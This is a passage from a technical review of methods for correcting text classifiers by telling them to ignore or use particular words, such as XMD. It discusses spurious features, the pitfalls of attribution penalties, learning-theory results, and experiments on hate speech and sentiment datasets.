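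With a single-text mark, a user could tell the classifier to ignore "no" in "there is no doubt that the room was dirty" but still use it in "no problems". A conditional rule, such as ignoring "no" before "doubt", would apply more broadly than a single-text mark but more narrowly than a word-wide one.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe the difference between "Spielberg" and "no" with two probabilities from the study of causation. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a text's true label would change if another suitable word replaced *w*. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that putting *w* into a text with a different label would give it the label *y*:

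$$\text{PN} = P\bigl(Y_{\text{without } w} \neq y \mid w \in x,\; Y = y\bigr),$$

$$\text{PS} = P\bigl(Y_{\text{with } w} = y \mid w \notin x,\; Y \neq y\bigr).$$

Here *Y* is the true label of the text *x*, and *Y* with a subscript is the label the text would have after the change. A director's name usually has a low PN and a low PS, because replacing or adding it leaves the opinion unchanged. A negation has a high PN but a low PS. Replacing "no" in "no problems" with "many" reverses the label, but adding "no" to an arbitrary negative review rarely makes it positive.

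Both kinds of word count as spurious under their definition, which measures a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS. But removing a word everywhere is appropriate only when its PN is low. Calculating PN exactly would require people to relabel many altered texts, though someone reading XMD's ranked list can judge it roughly by asking whether replacing the word would change the label.

Whether a classifier should ignore a word can depend on context, even when the word is a name. Joshi, Pan and He point to a review that says a film is on a similar level to "Titanic", where the title carries the opinion. Names of religious groups may also be partly necessary for detecting hate speech. A post demanding the deportation of "all Muslims" is hateful, but the same demand about "all spies" might not be.

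Joshi, Pan and He found that removing a necessary feature can make a classifier less accurate. They trained RoBERTa on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They studied two features, the overlap in words between the two sentences and a pair of exclamation marks they had added to some examples, mostly ones labelled "neither". They balanced the training data so that neither feature predicted the label, then repeatedly removed traces of each feature from the network's internal representation. Removing the exclamation marks had little effect on accuracy, but removing word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on the group of examples they tracked, such as pairs that share most of their words although one doesn't follow from the other. This procedure differs from penalising attribution scores, but it is also meant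 to make a network ignore a feature everywhere.

### Why word counts cannot decide which words to ignore

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues take a stricter view of what is spurious in *Competency Problems* (2021). They argue that in tasks that require understanding language, no single word should reveal anything about the label. Even "amazing" should not count as evidence of a positive review by itself, because it can appear in a negation, a metaphor or a sarcastic remark. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems.

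They also propose a statistical test for words that break the condition. If a word occurs *n* times, a share *p̂* of them with a given label, and chance alone would give a share *p*₀, the test calculates

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}} .$$

With two equally common labels, a word that occurs in 400 reviews, 300 of them positive, has *z* = 0.25 / 0.025 = 10. Gardner and colleagues applied the test to a vocabulary of 28,000 words with a strict correction for testing so many at once, which puts the threshold at about 5. Both "Spielberg" and "amazing" would exceed it with these counts, so the test cannot distinguish a name that happens to appear in positive reviews from a word that expresses praise. Very common words can exceed it with only a slight imbalance. For a word that occurs in 10,000 reviews, it is enough for just 52.5% of them to be positive.

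In a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the words most strongly associated with some labels included "for", "to" and "there". A classifier trained on the collection learned such associations. Gardner and colleagues tested it on single words. For each label, they compared the 50 words most associated with it to 50 that were least associated. The classifier's average probability for the label was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the most associated words. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how the classifier treats the same words in a sentence.

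Removing every word that Gardner and colleagues consider spurious would leave the classifier almost no words to use, and they do not propose doing so. They concede that relying on "amazing" is useful for sorting film reviews, but they object that it allows a classifier to score well on a test of language understanding without understanding language.

The analysis supports changing the data instead, by having people edit existing texts to make new examples. These edits should change the label about half the time, regardless of which words they alter. In a set of yes-or-no questions where edits changed the answer at a median rate of 43%, almost no word still predicted the answer after editing. In a set of film reviews where every edit reversed the label, words were about as predictive as before. Unlike a word-wide removal, editing the data can weaken the link between "no" and a label while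 still letting the classifier use "no".

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that a link between a word and a label is a poor guide to whether a classifier should use the word. He constructs a small artificial language of restaurant reviews. In one version, reviewers tend to praise pizza and criticise sushi. If 80% of the pizza reviews are positive, "pizza" predicts the label. But replacing it with "sushi" would not change whether a given review is positive, so a classifier should ignore the word.

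The reverse can also happen. Suppose that four kinds of review are equally common:

| | "delicious" | "disappointing" |
|---|---|---|
| "was" | positive | negative |
| "wasn't" | negative | positive |

Each word appears in as many positive reviews as negative ones, so none of them predicts the label alone. But changing any one word reverses the label, and a classifier that ignored the difference between "was" and "wasn't" would get only half the reviews right. A test based on word counts would not flag any of these words as a problem, but it would not show that the classifier needs them either.

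Eisenstein concludes that identifying spurious words requires knowledge of the task, which supports having a person choose the words, as XMD does. He suggests focusing on features that predict the label in the data even though changing them would not change the true label. These features are also the best candidates for a word-wide mark.

### Substitute words

Suppose "Steven" and "Spielberg" always occur together in the training reviews, and each has a weight of 1 in a linear classifier. Together they add 2 to the output. If the user marks "Spielberg" as a word to ignore, training can reduce its weight to 0 and raise the weight of "Steven" to 2. Every training prediction stays the same, so the task loss doesn't change, and the penalty on "Spielberg" falls to 0. The classifier now ignores "Spielberg", as instructed, but naming the director in a review still adds 2 to the output.

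The correction can make some new predictions worse. "Steven" used to add 1 to the score of a review of a Steven Soderbergh film, and now it adds 2. The user could remove "Steven" as well, which should be easier to notice after retraining because it has moved up the list. But if ten words always occur together, the model can still get the whole signal from any one left unmarked. Perfect overlap is the worst case. If "Steven" also appeared in many reviews without "Spielberg", half of them negative, a large weight on it would cause errors that training would try to correct.

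Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove related results for linear models with more features than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and Khani and Liang assume that training chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares. In one of their cases, the only training example has a target of 2, and its three features, one genuine and two spurious, all equal 1. Training gives each feature a weight of 2/3. Removing one spurious feature raises the other two weights to 1, so the model relies 50% more on the remaining spurious feature.

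Removing a spurious feature can also reduce accuracy when the feature adds no information of its own. In another of Khani and Liang's examples, the target is 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are genuine features, and the spurious feature is *s* = *z*₁ + *kz*₂ for some number *k*. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so it gives no information about *z*₂.

- Without *s*, the smallest weights that fit give the prediction 2*z*₁, which ignores *z*₂.
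- With *s*, the smallest weights give *z*₁ + *s*, which equals 2*z*₁ + *kz*₂.

The correct weight for *z*₂ is 2. If *k* is 1.5, the model with the spurious feature is off by 0.5 and the model without it by 2, so removing the feature quadruples the error in that weight. If *k* is −1, the errors are 3 and 2, and removal helps. The training example is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Khani and Liang prove that removal is not guaranteed to help even when the data is balanced so that the spurious feature is unrelated to the label.

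These proofs concern noiseless linear regression, so they show what can happen rather than how often it happens in a network such as BERT. Later checks on corrected models address that question. Single-text marks have the same weakness. If a user marks only "Spielberg" in one review, the classifier can rely on "Steven" in that review instead.

### A score of zero without independence

A penalty can reduce a word's score to 0 while the classifier continues to depend on the word. Let *x* be 1 if a word is present and 0 if someone has deleted it, and suppose the classifier's output is

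$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - 2x).$$

The output levels off at *x* = 0.5, so at *x* = 1 input times gradient gives the word a score of 0, although deleting the word would change the output from 1 to 0. This is the failure described earlier. Integrated gradients give it a score of 1. The example is rescaled from one in Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced integrated gradients.

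Retraining can move a classifier into such a flat region. If the 2 in the formula is replaced with an adjustable number *k*, the output and the word's score are both 0.5 when *k* is 0.5. Training can reduce the score to 0 by lowering *k* to 0, as the user intended, or by raising *k* above 1, where the output levels off before *x* reaches 1. If the text's true label is positive, raising *k* also reduces the task loss. The user would then see the score fall from 0.5 to 0 while the word's actual influence rose from 0.5 to 1.

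Integrated gradients rule out this error when the text and the baseline differ in only one word, because Sundararajan and colleagues require that word to get a non-zero score whenever the two outputs differ. They also require a score of 0 for any word the output never depends on. When several words differ, neither rule guarantees that the output is independent of a word with a score of 0.

"No problems" again provides a counterexample. Let *x*₁ indicate whether "problems" is present and *x*₂ whether "no" is present, and take the output

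$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1(2x_2 - 1),$$

where positive values mean a favourable review. "Problems" alone gives −1, "no problems" gives 1, and an empty text gives 0. On the path from the empty text to "no problems", the slope for "problems" rises steadily from −1 to 1, so it averages 0. Integrated gradients therefore give "problems" a score of 0 and "no" a score of 1, although deleting "problems" would change the output from 1 to 0.

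A single-text mark on "problems" in this review would change nothing, because the word's score already matches its target. A word-wide mark would also apply to reviews that say only "problems", where the word scores −1, so the penalty would have something to correct. This advantage exists only if the training set includes such reviews. Teso and colleagues' principles for interactive tools include always honouring feedback, since users may otherwise stop giving it, but a score of 0 is not enough to confirm that the system has done so.

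### Faults that are not single words

Some faults don't correspond to any word on the list. Suppose a classifier has learned that long reviews tend to be positive and adds 0.01 to its output for every word. A review of 100 different words gets 1.00 from its length, and still gets 0.99 if the user removes one of those words. Correcting the fault this way would require removing the entire vocabulary, including the words that express opinions. The list wouldn't reveal the fault clearly either, because length would add the same small amount to every word's score.

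Word order causes a different problem. "The actor paid the doctor" and "the doctor paid the actor" contain the same words, so no choice of words to ignore can teach a classifier to tell them apart. Joshi, Pan and He tested BERT on sentence pairs whose second sentence used only words from the first. It was right on 99.2% of the pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, but on only 12.9% of the others. It seems to have treated shared words as proof that one sentence follows from the other. Overlap is a relation between two sentences, so ignoring "doctor" would not correct this. The 12.9% may overstate the problem, because the test pairs also used constructions that were rare in training. BERT was right on 82.5% of more ordinary high-overlap pairs where the second sentence did not follow.

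Topic and style usually involve many words. A classifier might associate informal writing with negative reviews and detect it from slang, contractions and missing capitals. Any of these clues can substitute for the others, so removing one or two would have little effect. Switching off an internal feature, as *FIND* allows, might work better if a single feature represented the style.

Single-text marks also consist of words, so they can't express these faults any better. They might still help someone discover one, because reading whole texts makes it easier to notice that all the misclassified reviews are short.

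### Guarantees from learning theory

Most mathematical guarantees for this kind of feedback concern people who point out relevant words rather than irrelevant ones. Poulis and Dasgupta study a model in which some topics determine a document's label and others do not. They prove that without feedback, even finding an assignment of labels to topics that is consistent with the data is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. If users also highlight relevant words, a simple counting method can recover the right assignment. When all the informative topics are equally common, the number of documents a person has to label grows in proportion to

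$$|P| \ln(Tk),$$

where |*P*| is the number of informative topics, *T* the number of all topics and *k* the number of labels. For 200 topics and 20 labels, the logarithm is about 8.3, so 20 informative topics require about 166 documents times a constant. The proof assumes that users' mistakes are not systematic. If many users highlighted the same misleading word, the method could learn the wrong assignment.

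They also analyse linear classifiers. Training usually penalises large weights, and their method penalises the weights of relevant words less, by a factor *c* greater than 1. This reduces a limit on how much worse the classifier can do on new texts than on its training texts. The main term in that limit is proportional to

$$\max_x \sqrt{\|x_R\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{c}\|x_o\|^2},$$

where ‖*x*_R‖² is the sum of squared word counts for the relevant words in a text and ‖*x*_o‖² is the sum for all other words. If these are 1 and 9, the term is √10, or 3.16, without feedback. With *c* = 20 it falls to √1.45, or 1.20. The advantage shrinks as labelled data accumulate, and in their simulations very generous feedback did some harm once labels were plentiful.

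By the same reasoning, ignoring one word should help only a little. In a text of 20 different words, deleting one reduces the term from √20 to √19, about 2.5%. The limit also applies only to new texts from the same source as the training texts. In those texts, a header such as "Posting" remains a useful clue, so the theory leaves out the main reason for removing it, which is to improve predictions on texts from other sources.

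Other theoretical work considers feedback that compares two texts. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) studies a classifier that learns from one example at a time. In the version described in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025), the classifier justifies each prediction by pointing to an earlier example with the same label. If the prediction is wrong, a teacher gives the right label and names a feature that the new example has and the earlier one lacks. For instance, if the classifier calls a horse a zebra and points to an earlier zebra, the teacher can reply that the new animal has no stripes.

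This feedback can let a classifier learn with very few mistakes. Dasgupta and colleagues give a bound on mistakes that depends on the size of the rule to be learned, not on the number of features that exist. Bar Oz and colleagues show that if *R* groups of examples each have a definition of at most *M* features, and all other examples share a default label, the best method makes at most *RM* mistakes. With five groups and three features each, that is at most 15 mistakes, however large the vocabulary. They also construct a problem that a learner can solve after one mistake with this kind of feedback, but for which there is no finite limit on mistakes if the learner sees only the labels.

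Telling a classifier to ignore a word gives it less information than telling it which word matters. Suppose that exactly one of 10,000 words determines the label and that three of them fit the training data equally well. Naming the right word leaves one candidate, while ruling out one of the three leaves two. The guarantees for discriminative features therefore do not apply to word-wide removals, even though both kinds of feedback consist of naming a feature.

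*Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) extends the earlier results to teachers who sometimes give wrong feedback, and its limits on mistakes still do not depend on the number of features. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that this is not possible for every problem. A learner could solve some problems with few mistakes under a perfect teacher, yet under an imperfect one no method can guarantee that its rate of avoidable mistakes will shrink towards zero. This does not happen when learning from labels alone, where a limit on mistakes with perfect labels also ensures that a method can cope with imperfect ones.

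## Experiments with simulated marks

In many tests of this kind of correction, a program supplies the marks instead of a user. It takes them from a word list compiled in advance or from a dataset in which annotators highlighted the words that justify each label. Researchers can then give many versions of a classifier exactly the same feedback and find out whether retraining works when the marks are good.

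The classifiers in these experiments are outdated. Most use BERT, which dates from 2018, or BigBird, a related model from 2020 that accepts longer texts. The oldest experiment used a small network with no pre-training. Ghitu and colleagues in 2025 and Harkare and colleagues in 2026 tested the newer penalties described earlier, but neither team marked a list of group names, so their results do not replicate the work below.

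### Removing group names in XMD

Lee and colleagues tested word-wide marks on a hate speech classifier. They fine-tuned BigBird-Base on STF, a dataset of sentences from the Stormfront forum. A program marked group names such as "black" and "muslims" as words to ignore. The names came from Kennedy and colleagues rather than from the classifier's own ranking. In one version, the penalty covered every training text that contained a group name, as it does when a user clicks "remove". A second version limited the penalty to texts that the original classifier had labelled correctly, and a third limited it to texts labelled incorrectly.

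The classifiers then labelled texts from three other collections: HatEval, which consists of tweets; the Gab Hate Corpus (GHC); and Latent Hatred, which focuses on indirect hate speech. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Texts with the penalty | Distance | STF | HatEval | GHC | Latent Hatred |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 89.5 | 88.2 | 64.5 | 67.2 |
| Correctly classified | Squared | 89.2 | 90.1 | 62.3 | 67.9 |
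| Correctly classified | Absolute | 89.1 | 90.1 | 59.3 | 64.9 |
| Incorrectly classified | Squared | 88.9 | 86.3 | 67.9 | 70.3 |
| Incorrectly classified | Absolute | 89.3 | 88.8 | 64.2 | 67.6 |
| All | Squared | 90.0 | 88.4 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| All | Absolute | 89.7 | 86.9 | 66.5 | 70.2 |

None of the six corrected classifiers beats the uncorrected one on all three outside collections. Of their 18 scores on these collections, ten are higher than the uncorrected classifier's and eight are lower. The 18 scores average 73.5%, compared with 73.3% for the uncorrected classifier. The biggest gain is 3.4 points and the biggest loss is 5.2, both on GHC.

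Penalising only the misclassified texts with squared error gave the best average, but a developer choosing by results on held-back STF sentences would have penalised all texts with squared error instead. That setting scored 90.0% on the held-back sentences but did slightly worse than no correction on the outside collections. Lee and colleagues conclude that the correction improves accuracy on both familiar and new texts, but their figures support this only for certain combinations of setting and collection.

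Accuracy is also an imprecise measure for this purpose. In Kennedy and colleagues' split of the Stormfront data, 246 of the 1,998 test sentences are hateful, so always answering "not hate" would be right 87.7% of the time. Ignoring group names should mainly reduce false alarms on harmless texts that mention a group. Overall accuracy combines those false alarms with missed hate speech and results on texts that mention no group, so it could hide a real improvement.

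Joshi and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Lee's, also trained BigBird-Base on Stormfront. Their uncorrected classifier scored 63.7% on HatEval and 89.4% on GHC, almost the reverse of the 88.2% and 64.5% in the XMD paper. The two headings may be swapped in one of the papers, though neither mentions it. If they are swapped in the XMD paper, its largest gain was on tweets rather than on Gab posts.

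### Single-text marks and the 18% claim

Lee and colleagues tested single-text marks on a different task, sorting reviews into positive and negative. They trained BigBird-Base on SST, a set of short film reviews in which annotators had highlighted the words that justify each label. These highlights served as the simulated user's marks. The penalty applied only to texts the classifier had labelled correctly. The outside collections were Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and Movies, a set of long film reviews.

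| Distance | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No penalty | 93.4 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| Squared | 94.7 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 94.5 |
| Absolute | 94.0 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 94.0 |

These results are much better. With the absolute distance, accuracy rose on every collection, and the average over the three outside ones went from 86.7% to 93.6%. With the squared distance, accuracy fell by 0.7 points on Amazon and rose on the others.

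According to the paper's summary, XMD improves accuracy on new texts "by up to 18%", but no accuracy gain in either table is that large. The largest is on Movies, where single-text marks raised accuracy from 82.0% to 94.5%, a gain of 12.5 percentage points, or about 15% of the starting score. The largest gain from word-wide marks was 3.4 points, about 5% of the starting score. The version published in 2023 has the same claim and the same two tables.

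Even the 12.5-point gain may be partly due to luck, because Lee and colleagues report one number per setting and don't measure variation between training runs. Joshi and colleagues trained the same model on SST three times without a penalty and got an average of 89.8% on Movies, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. A starting score of 82.0% is therefore below average but not unusual. Adding a squared penalty based on input-times-gradient scores barely raised their average on Movies, to 90.0%, while the absolute penalty raised it to 95.5%.

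The two XMD tables do not show that single-text marks work better than word-wide ones, because the tasks and instructions both differ. Highlights identify the reasons for a label, while the list of group names identifies words that are not reasons. A classifier can learn a good deal about sentiment from highlights, since a reviewer's opinion is usually in the words, but it learns nothing about what hate speech looks like from being told to ignore "muslims".

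### How long the marking takes

The two students took about 60 seconds per text with XMD and about 110 seconds when they marked important words from scratch, without seeing a classifier's scores. They annotated 50 texts, and Lee and colleagues gave them different ones for each method.

Lee and colleagues then simulated how accuracy would change with the time available. Both ways of marking gave higher accuracy than no marks, and XMD's advantage was clearest with less than an hour of annotation, especially on outside reviews. Part of the time saved could come from people accepting the on-screen scores instead of judging for themselves, which a test of speed alone would not reveal. The test also covered only single-text marks, and nobody timed a person going down the ranked list, reading examples and deciding which words to remove.

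Joshi and colleagues ran a larger timing study with 178 crowd workers and 200 SST texts. Labelling a text took 141 seconds on average, highlighting the reasons for a known label took 110, and doing both took 263. They used these times to compare ways of improving a classifier that had started with 1,000 labelled texts. On average, highlighting 16 texts, which takes half an hour, improved the classifier about as much as labelling 615 new ones, which takes 24 hours. When more time was available, labelling new texts worked better than highlighting.

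It is surprising that 16 highlighted texts should matter so much, and another of their experiments gives reason for caution. They used the full SST training set and varied the share of texts with highlights:

| Share of texts with highlights | Accuracy on Movies, random choice | Accuracy on Movies, chosen by low word scores |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| 5% | 92.4 | 96.5 |
| 15% | 86.2 | 95.3 |
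| 50% | 89.8 | 93.5 |
| 100% | 95.5 | 95.5 |

Marking more texts did not reliably produce a better classifier. When texts were chosen at random, marking 15% of them produced a worse classifier than marking none. Choosing texts in which even the highest word scores were low, so that no word stood out, worked better, and marking 5% of the texts was then enough to match the full set. This somewhat weakens the argument that word-wide marks save effort. If a small, well-chosen selection of single-text marks is enough, the one click needed for a word-wide mark should be compared with that selection rather than with marks on every text. However, the experiment was about learning which words express an opinion. Nobody has shown that marking "Spielberg" in 5% of the reviews that mention the name would make a classifier ignore it in the rest.

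### Both kinds of mark on the same task

Joshi and colleagues also compared word lists with single-text highlights, using the same model and SST training texts. Their list combined two existing sentiment dictionaries, AFINN and SenticNet, into about 170,000 words and phrases. They dropped 136 entries on which the dictionaries disagreed. Of the training texts, 93% contained at least one listed word. They applied no penalty to the other 7% in either condition, so that the highlights would not have an advantage from covering more texts.

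The list contained words the classifier should use, rather than words it should ignore. Listed words had a target score of 1 and all others had a target of 0. If "Spielberg" was not on the list, it would have a target of 0, as would "the", "camera" and thousands of other words. The comparison can show whether a general word list is a good substitute for text-by-text judgements, but it does not test the removal of a single word.

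The results below are accuracies averaged over three runs, for two ways of calculating word scores. "Attention" scores come from the weights that the model's last layer gives to words. The Huber distance equals half the squared error here, as explained earlier.

| Word scores | Distance | Marks | Amazon | Yelp | Movies |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| – | No penalty | – | 90.72 | 92.07 | 89.83 |
| Input times gradient | Absolute | Single-text | 92.02 | 94.55 | 95.50 |
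| Input times gradient | Absolute | Word list | 92.02 | 94.10 | 95.83 |
| Input times gradient | Huber | Single-text | 90.43 | 92.38 | 91.83 |
| Input times gradient | Huber | Word list | 91.05 | 93.88 | 94.00 |
| Attention | Absolute | Single-text | 92.18 | 94.75 | 96.17 |
| Attention | Absolute | Word list | 91.73 | 94.65 | 94.33 |
| Attention | Huber | Single-text | 91.93 | 94.55 | 96.00 |
| Attention | Huber | Word list | 91.90 | 94.08 | 95.83 |

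The word list did about as well as the highlights, with a gap of at most 2.2 points. It was better on all three collections in one setting and worse on all three in the two attention settings. On the SST test set, neither kind of mark made much difference. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a dictionary contains general knowledge about sentiment, while highlights partly reflect how people write about films. This would explain why a list not tailored to SST could match the highlights on restaurant reviews.

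Another experiment used film reviews that people had edited to reverse their meaning, and measured how often a classifier labelled both the original and every edited version correctly. Without a penalty, this happened for 73.9% of the reviews. A penalty using input times gradient and the absolute distance raised the share to 81.5% with highlights and 83.5% with the word list.

Those last figures may be wrong. For the word list, the paper prints the same accuracy and standard deviation on edited reviews for both distance measures. This is true with gradient scores and again with attention scores, yet different training procedures are unlikely to agree to two decimal places. The figures for UNIREX, a third scoring method that uses a separately trained model to produce the scores, are also doubtful. Three of the four accuracies printed for the word list with the absolute distance are identical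 to those given elsewhere in the paper for highlights, so UNIREX is not included in the table above.

The word list did worse on short artificial sentences that test particular skills, such as coping with typing errors or negation. Several classifiers trained with highlights failed less often than the uncorrected one, but only one trained with the list did. Joshi and colleagues think harder cases need knowledge that a dictionary lacks, which fits the earlier point about "no problems".

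### Whether removing group names reduces false alarms

Two older experiments measured how often a classifier flags harmless texts because they mention a group, which the XMD tables don't report. Liu and Avci applied their penalty on identity terms to a small network trained on 95,692 Wikipedia comments, 9.7% of which annotators had labelled toxic.

They tested the result on artificial sentences made from templates. "Being [identity] is wonderful" is harmless whichever term fills the gap, and "I hate [identity]" is toxic. The test adds up how far the false alarm rate for each term *z* departs from the overall rate:

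$$\sum_z \bigl|\text{FPR}_z - \text{FPR}_{\text{overall}}\bigr|,$$

where FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags. If the overall rate is 5% and the rates for three terms are 15%, 5% and 2%, the sum is 0.10 + 0 + 0.03 = 0.13. A sum of 0 means that the classifier treats all the terms alike.

Ordinary training gave a sum of 2.77, and training with the penalty gave 0.01. The equivalent sum for missed toxic sentences fell from 3.51 to 0.11. Replacing all identity terms with one placeholder necessarily brought both sums to 0. The classifier trained with the penalty was the best at separating toxic sentences from harmless ones. Given a random sentence of each kind, it scored the toxic one higher 95.2% of the time, compared with 93.0% for the placeholder and 88.5% for ordinary training.

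Liu and Avci also tried a simpler remedy, counting errors on comments with identity terms ten times as heavily during training. This weighting does not identify which word in a comment the classifier should ignore, and it left the false alarm sum at 2.90, slightly worse than ordinary training.

The improvement was smaller in real comments. Among Wikipedia comments containing identity terms, false alarms fell from 1.1% to 0.8% of all comments, while missed toxic comments rose from 5.7% to 5.8%. The placeholder reduced false alarms to the same level but raised misses to 8.1%. Template sentences exaggerate the benefit because they differ only in the marked word, so any classifier that ignores the word will pass. They confirm that the instruction worked in those sentences but are less informative about ordinary writing. Liu and Avci acknowledge that such sentences may also reflect the biases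 of the people who wrote them.

Kennedy and colleagues used *New York Times* articles, 500 for each group term. Based on the accuracy figures given earlier, deletion and the stronger penalty each more than halved the false alarms for BERT trained on Gab posts. The variation across their ten runs is far too small to explain the difference.

The results differed somewhat on Stormfront, where BERT flagged 7.7% of the articles after ordinary training, 7.5% after deletion of the ten terms and 4.6% with the stronger penalty. The penalty cut false alarms by about two-fifths, while deletion had almost no effect. The classifier still found 54.4% of the hateful sentences. The standard deviations were 4.1 points for ordinary BERT and 2.0 for the penalty, so this result is less certain than the one for Gab, though the effect is in the same direction.

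Kennedy and colleagues also deleted the terms from a bag-of-words logistic regression. This reduced the share of articles it flagged from 24.4% to 10.3% when it was trained on Gab, and from 33.2% to 18.7% when it was trained on Stormfront. A deleted word cannot influence such a classifier, so the remaining false alarms must come from other words. Some of these may be substitutes for the deleted names, and others may be common in reports about violence and conflict. In either case, marking every term on the list would leave a large share of the false alarms.

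In tests that deleted between 0 and 25 randomly selected terms, deleting more terms reduced false alarms but worsened hate speech detection. Kennedy and colleagues infer that a classifier needs to connect group names with their context rather than lose them.

The news test has two limitations. A classifier that never labels anything as hate would get a perfect score, so the result must be read together with performance on hateful posts. Kennedy and colleagues also chose the articles using the same terms that they penalised, so the test does not show how the classifier handles text about groups whose names were not on the list.

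### When the penalty increased the bias

Joshi and colleagues penalised group names too, and their result contradicts the other two. They trained BigBird-Base on Stormfront and used the same sum of differences in false alarm rates, where lower is better:

| Penalty | Stormfront | HatEval | GHC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.11 | 1.64 | 1.09 |
| Squared | 2.18 | 1.99 | 1.50 |
| Absolute | 1.39 | 1.80 | 1.43 |
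| Order | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.59 |

With the squared and absolute distances, the two that XMD offers, the classifier treated groups less equally than before on all three collections. Only the order loss, which requires important words to score higher than unimportant ones, reduced the differences between groups. It also raised accuracy on GHC from 89.4% to 92.8%, the only significant accuracy gain in the experiment.

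This may be because Joshi and colleagues used the reversed targets described earlier. Unlike the targets used in XMD or by Liu and Avci, these push the scores of all unmarked words towards 1.

A detail of the scoring could have made matters worse. Before comparing a word's score *a* with its target, Joshi and colleagues converted it to a number between 0 and 1:

$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-100a}} .$$

A word with no influence has *a* = 0, which gives *r* = 0.5. The target for *r* is 0, so training has to make *a* negative to get close to it. At *a* = −0.05, for instance, *r* is about 0.007. The word then counts against the text's true label instead of having no influence. A group name in a harmless post thus becomes evidence of hate, and about 87% of the Stormfront training sentences in Kennedy and colleagues' split are harmless.

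The order loss avoids this problem, because a group name with a score of 0 satisfies it as long as no other word in the text scores lower. Joshi and colleagues instead attribute its success to its being less strict. Nobody has tested the two explanations against each other, and the three studies differ in their models, data and test sentences. Still, the conflict suggests that "set this word's score to 0" can mean different things in different programs. If XMD converts scores with the same formula, clicking "remove" could have the same side effect.

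### Adding words when examples are scarce

Liu and Avci tested their target of 1 for toxic words with different amounts of training data. With 5% of the comments, the average score of "moron" rose from 0.002 to 0.462, and the classifier was much more accurate than one trained on the same data without marks. The advantage was also large with 1% of the data, but it shrank as the training set grew, because the classifier trained without marks learned to use the toxic words by itself.

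With little data, though, a rule that flagged any comment containing a listed word did better than either network. The networks overtook the rule only once they had enough examples to learn something that was not on the list. Someone with a good list of toxic words and very few labelled comments might as well use the list directly.

This pattern probably does not hold for removals. More data of the same kind will teach a classifier that "moron" is toxic, but will not teach it to ignore "gay" if the word keeps appearing in toxic comments. Without the penalty, Liu and Avci's network still relied on the word after training on the full set.

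### Corrections between one text and all texts

Some systems apply a correction beyond the text where it was made, but not to every text containing the word. Teso and Kersting's CAIPI, the 2019 method of added copies mentioned earlier, learned from simulated corrections of single examples. When the classifier gave the right label partly for the wrong reasons, the simulated user pointed out the irrelevant parts to change in the copies. Like XMD's marks, these single-text marks require a correct prediction. Whether they affect other texts depends on the classifier.

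In *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, Yao and colleagues (2021) argue that penalising a fixed list of words adjusts only the scores of those words and doesn't capture well how words work together. In their method, people describe a fault in ordinary language, and a program translates the description into a rule that applies to every training text meeting its conditions. For example, a person could tell a hate speech classifier to ignore "muslims" unless a word such as "deport" appears nearby. The method can also change the joint effect of two words, which would suit "no problems" better than separate scores for "no" and "problems".

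Yao and colleagues report better performance on texts from a new source, and fairer predictions, in two classification tasks. They chose their training settings by the F1 score on labelled texts from the new source, which is reasonable when that source is known in advance. But an XMD user who removes "Spielberg" as a precaution may not know where the classifier will be used next, and so would have no labelled texts for choosing the settings.

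Conditional rules also require more decisions from the person who writes them. Removing "muslims" everywhere takes one decision, but a rule about "deport" takes several, such as whether to include "expel" and how near the word has to be. With a stored set of explanations, these decisions are made before the experiment begins.

### What a perfect simulated user cannot show

A simulated user marks every word on its list, including words that a person might never come across. Kennedy and colleagues' BERT classifier wrongly labelled a *New York Times* sentence containing the group name "Black" as hate. When they ranked words by their average BERT scores, "Muslim" was 20th and "Black" was not in the top 20. Someone who read only the first 20 words would have missed "Black", but the simulated user marked both.

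The program also makes no judgment about what a word means in context. Liu and Avci admit that their penalty makes the classifier disregard an identity term even when the writer uses it as an insult. A person reading such a comment might leave the term unmarked, and another might mark "terrorists" along with "muslims". Retraining would apply wrong marks as well as right ones, but the lists in these experiments contain no deliberate mistakes, so the results do not indicate how much damage a few wrong marks would do.

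In other respects, a person could outperform the program. Nobody compiling a list of group names would think to add "nitrous", but a person who saw it in BERT's ranking could remove it. In a second round, a person could also have removed "stayed", which entered the top 20 only after the correction. Joshi and colleagues note that work on these penalties generally collects feedback once and trains once, and they propose testing several rounds in which people respond to the weaknesses of the latest model. The program would have no new words to mark in a second round, because it has already marked every word on its fixed list.

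## Experiments in which people choose the words

Unlike a simulated user, a person may remove a word the classifier needs, or keep a misleading word because it looks reasonable. The experiments below measured how well people choose words and how their choices affect a classifier. None used XMD's penalty or a model like BERT. Participants edited simpler classifiers, mostly by adding or deleting words or changing their importance, so the results are better evidence about human judgement than about XMD's way of retraining.

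### Picking useful words from a few texts

People can often recognise useful words before a classifier has enough examples to find them. Raghavan, Madani and Jones tested this in *InterActive Feature Selection* with six graduate students and two company employees. The classification tasks included telling baseball posts from hockey posts and finding news stories about Hurricane Mitch. For each task, the researchers mixed the 20 most informative words with less informative ones, showed participants the words one at a time and asked whether each was relevant.

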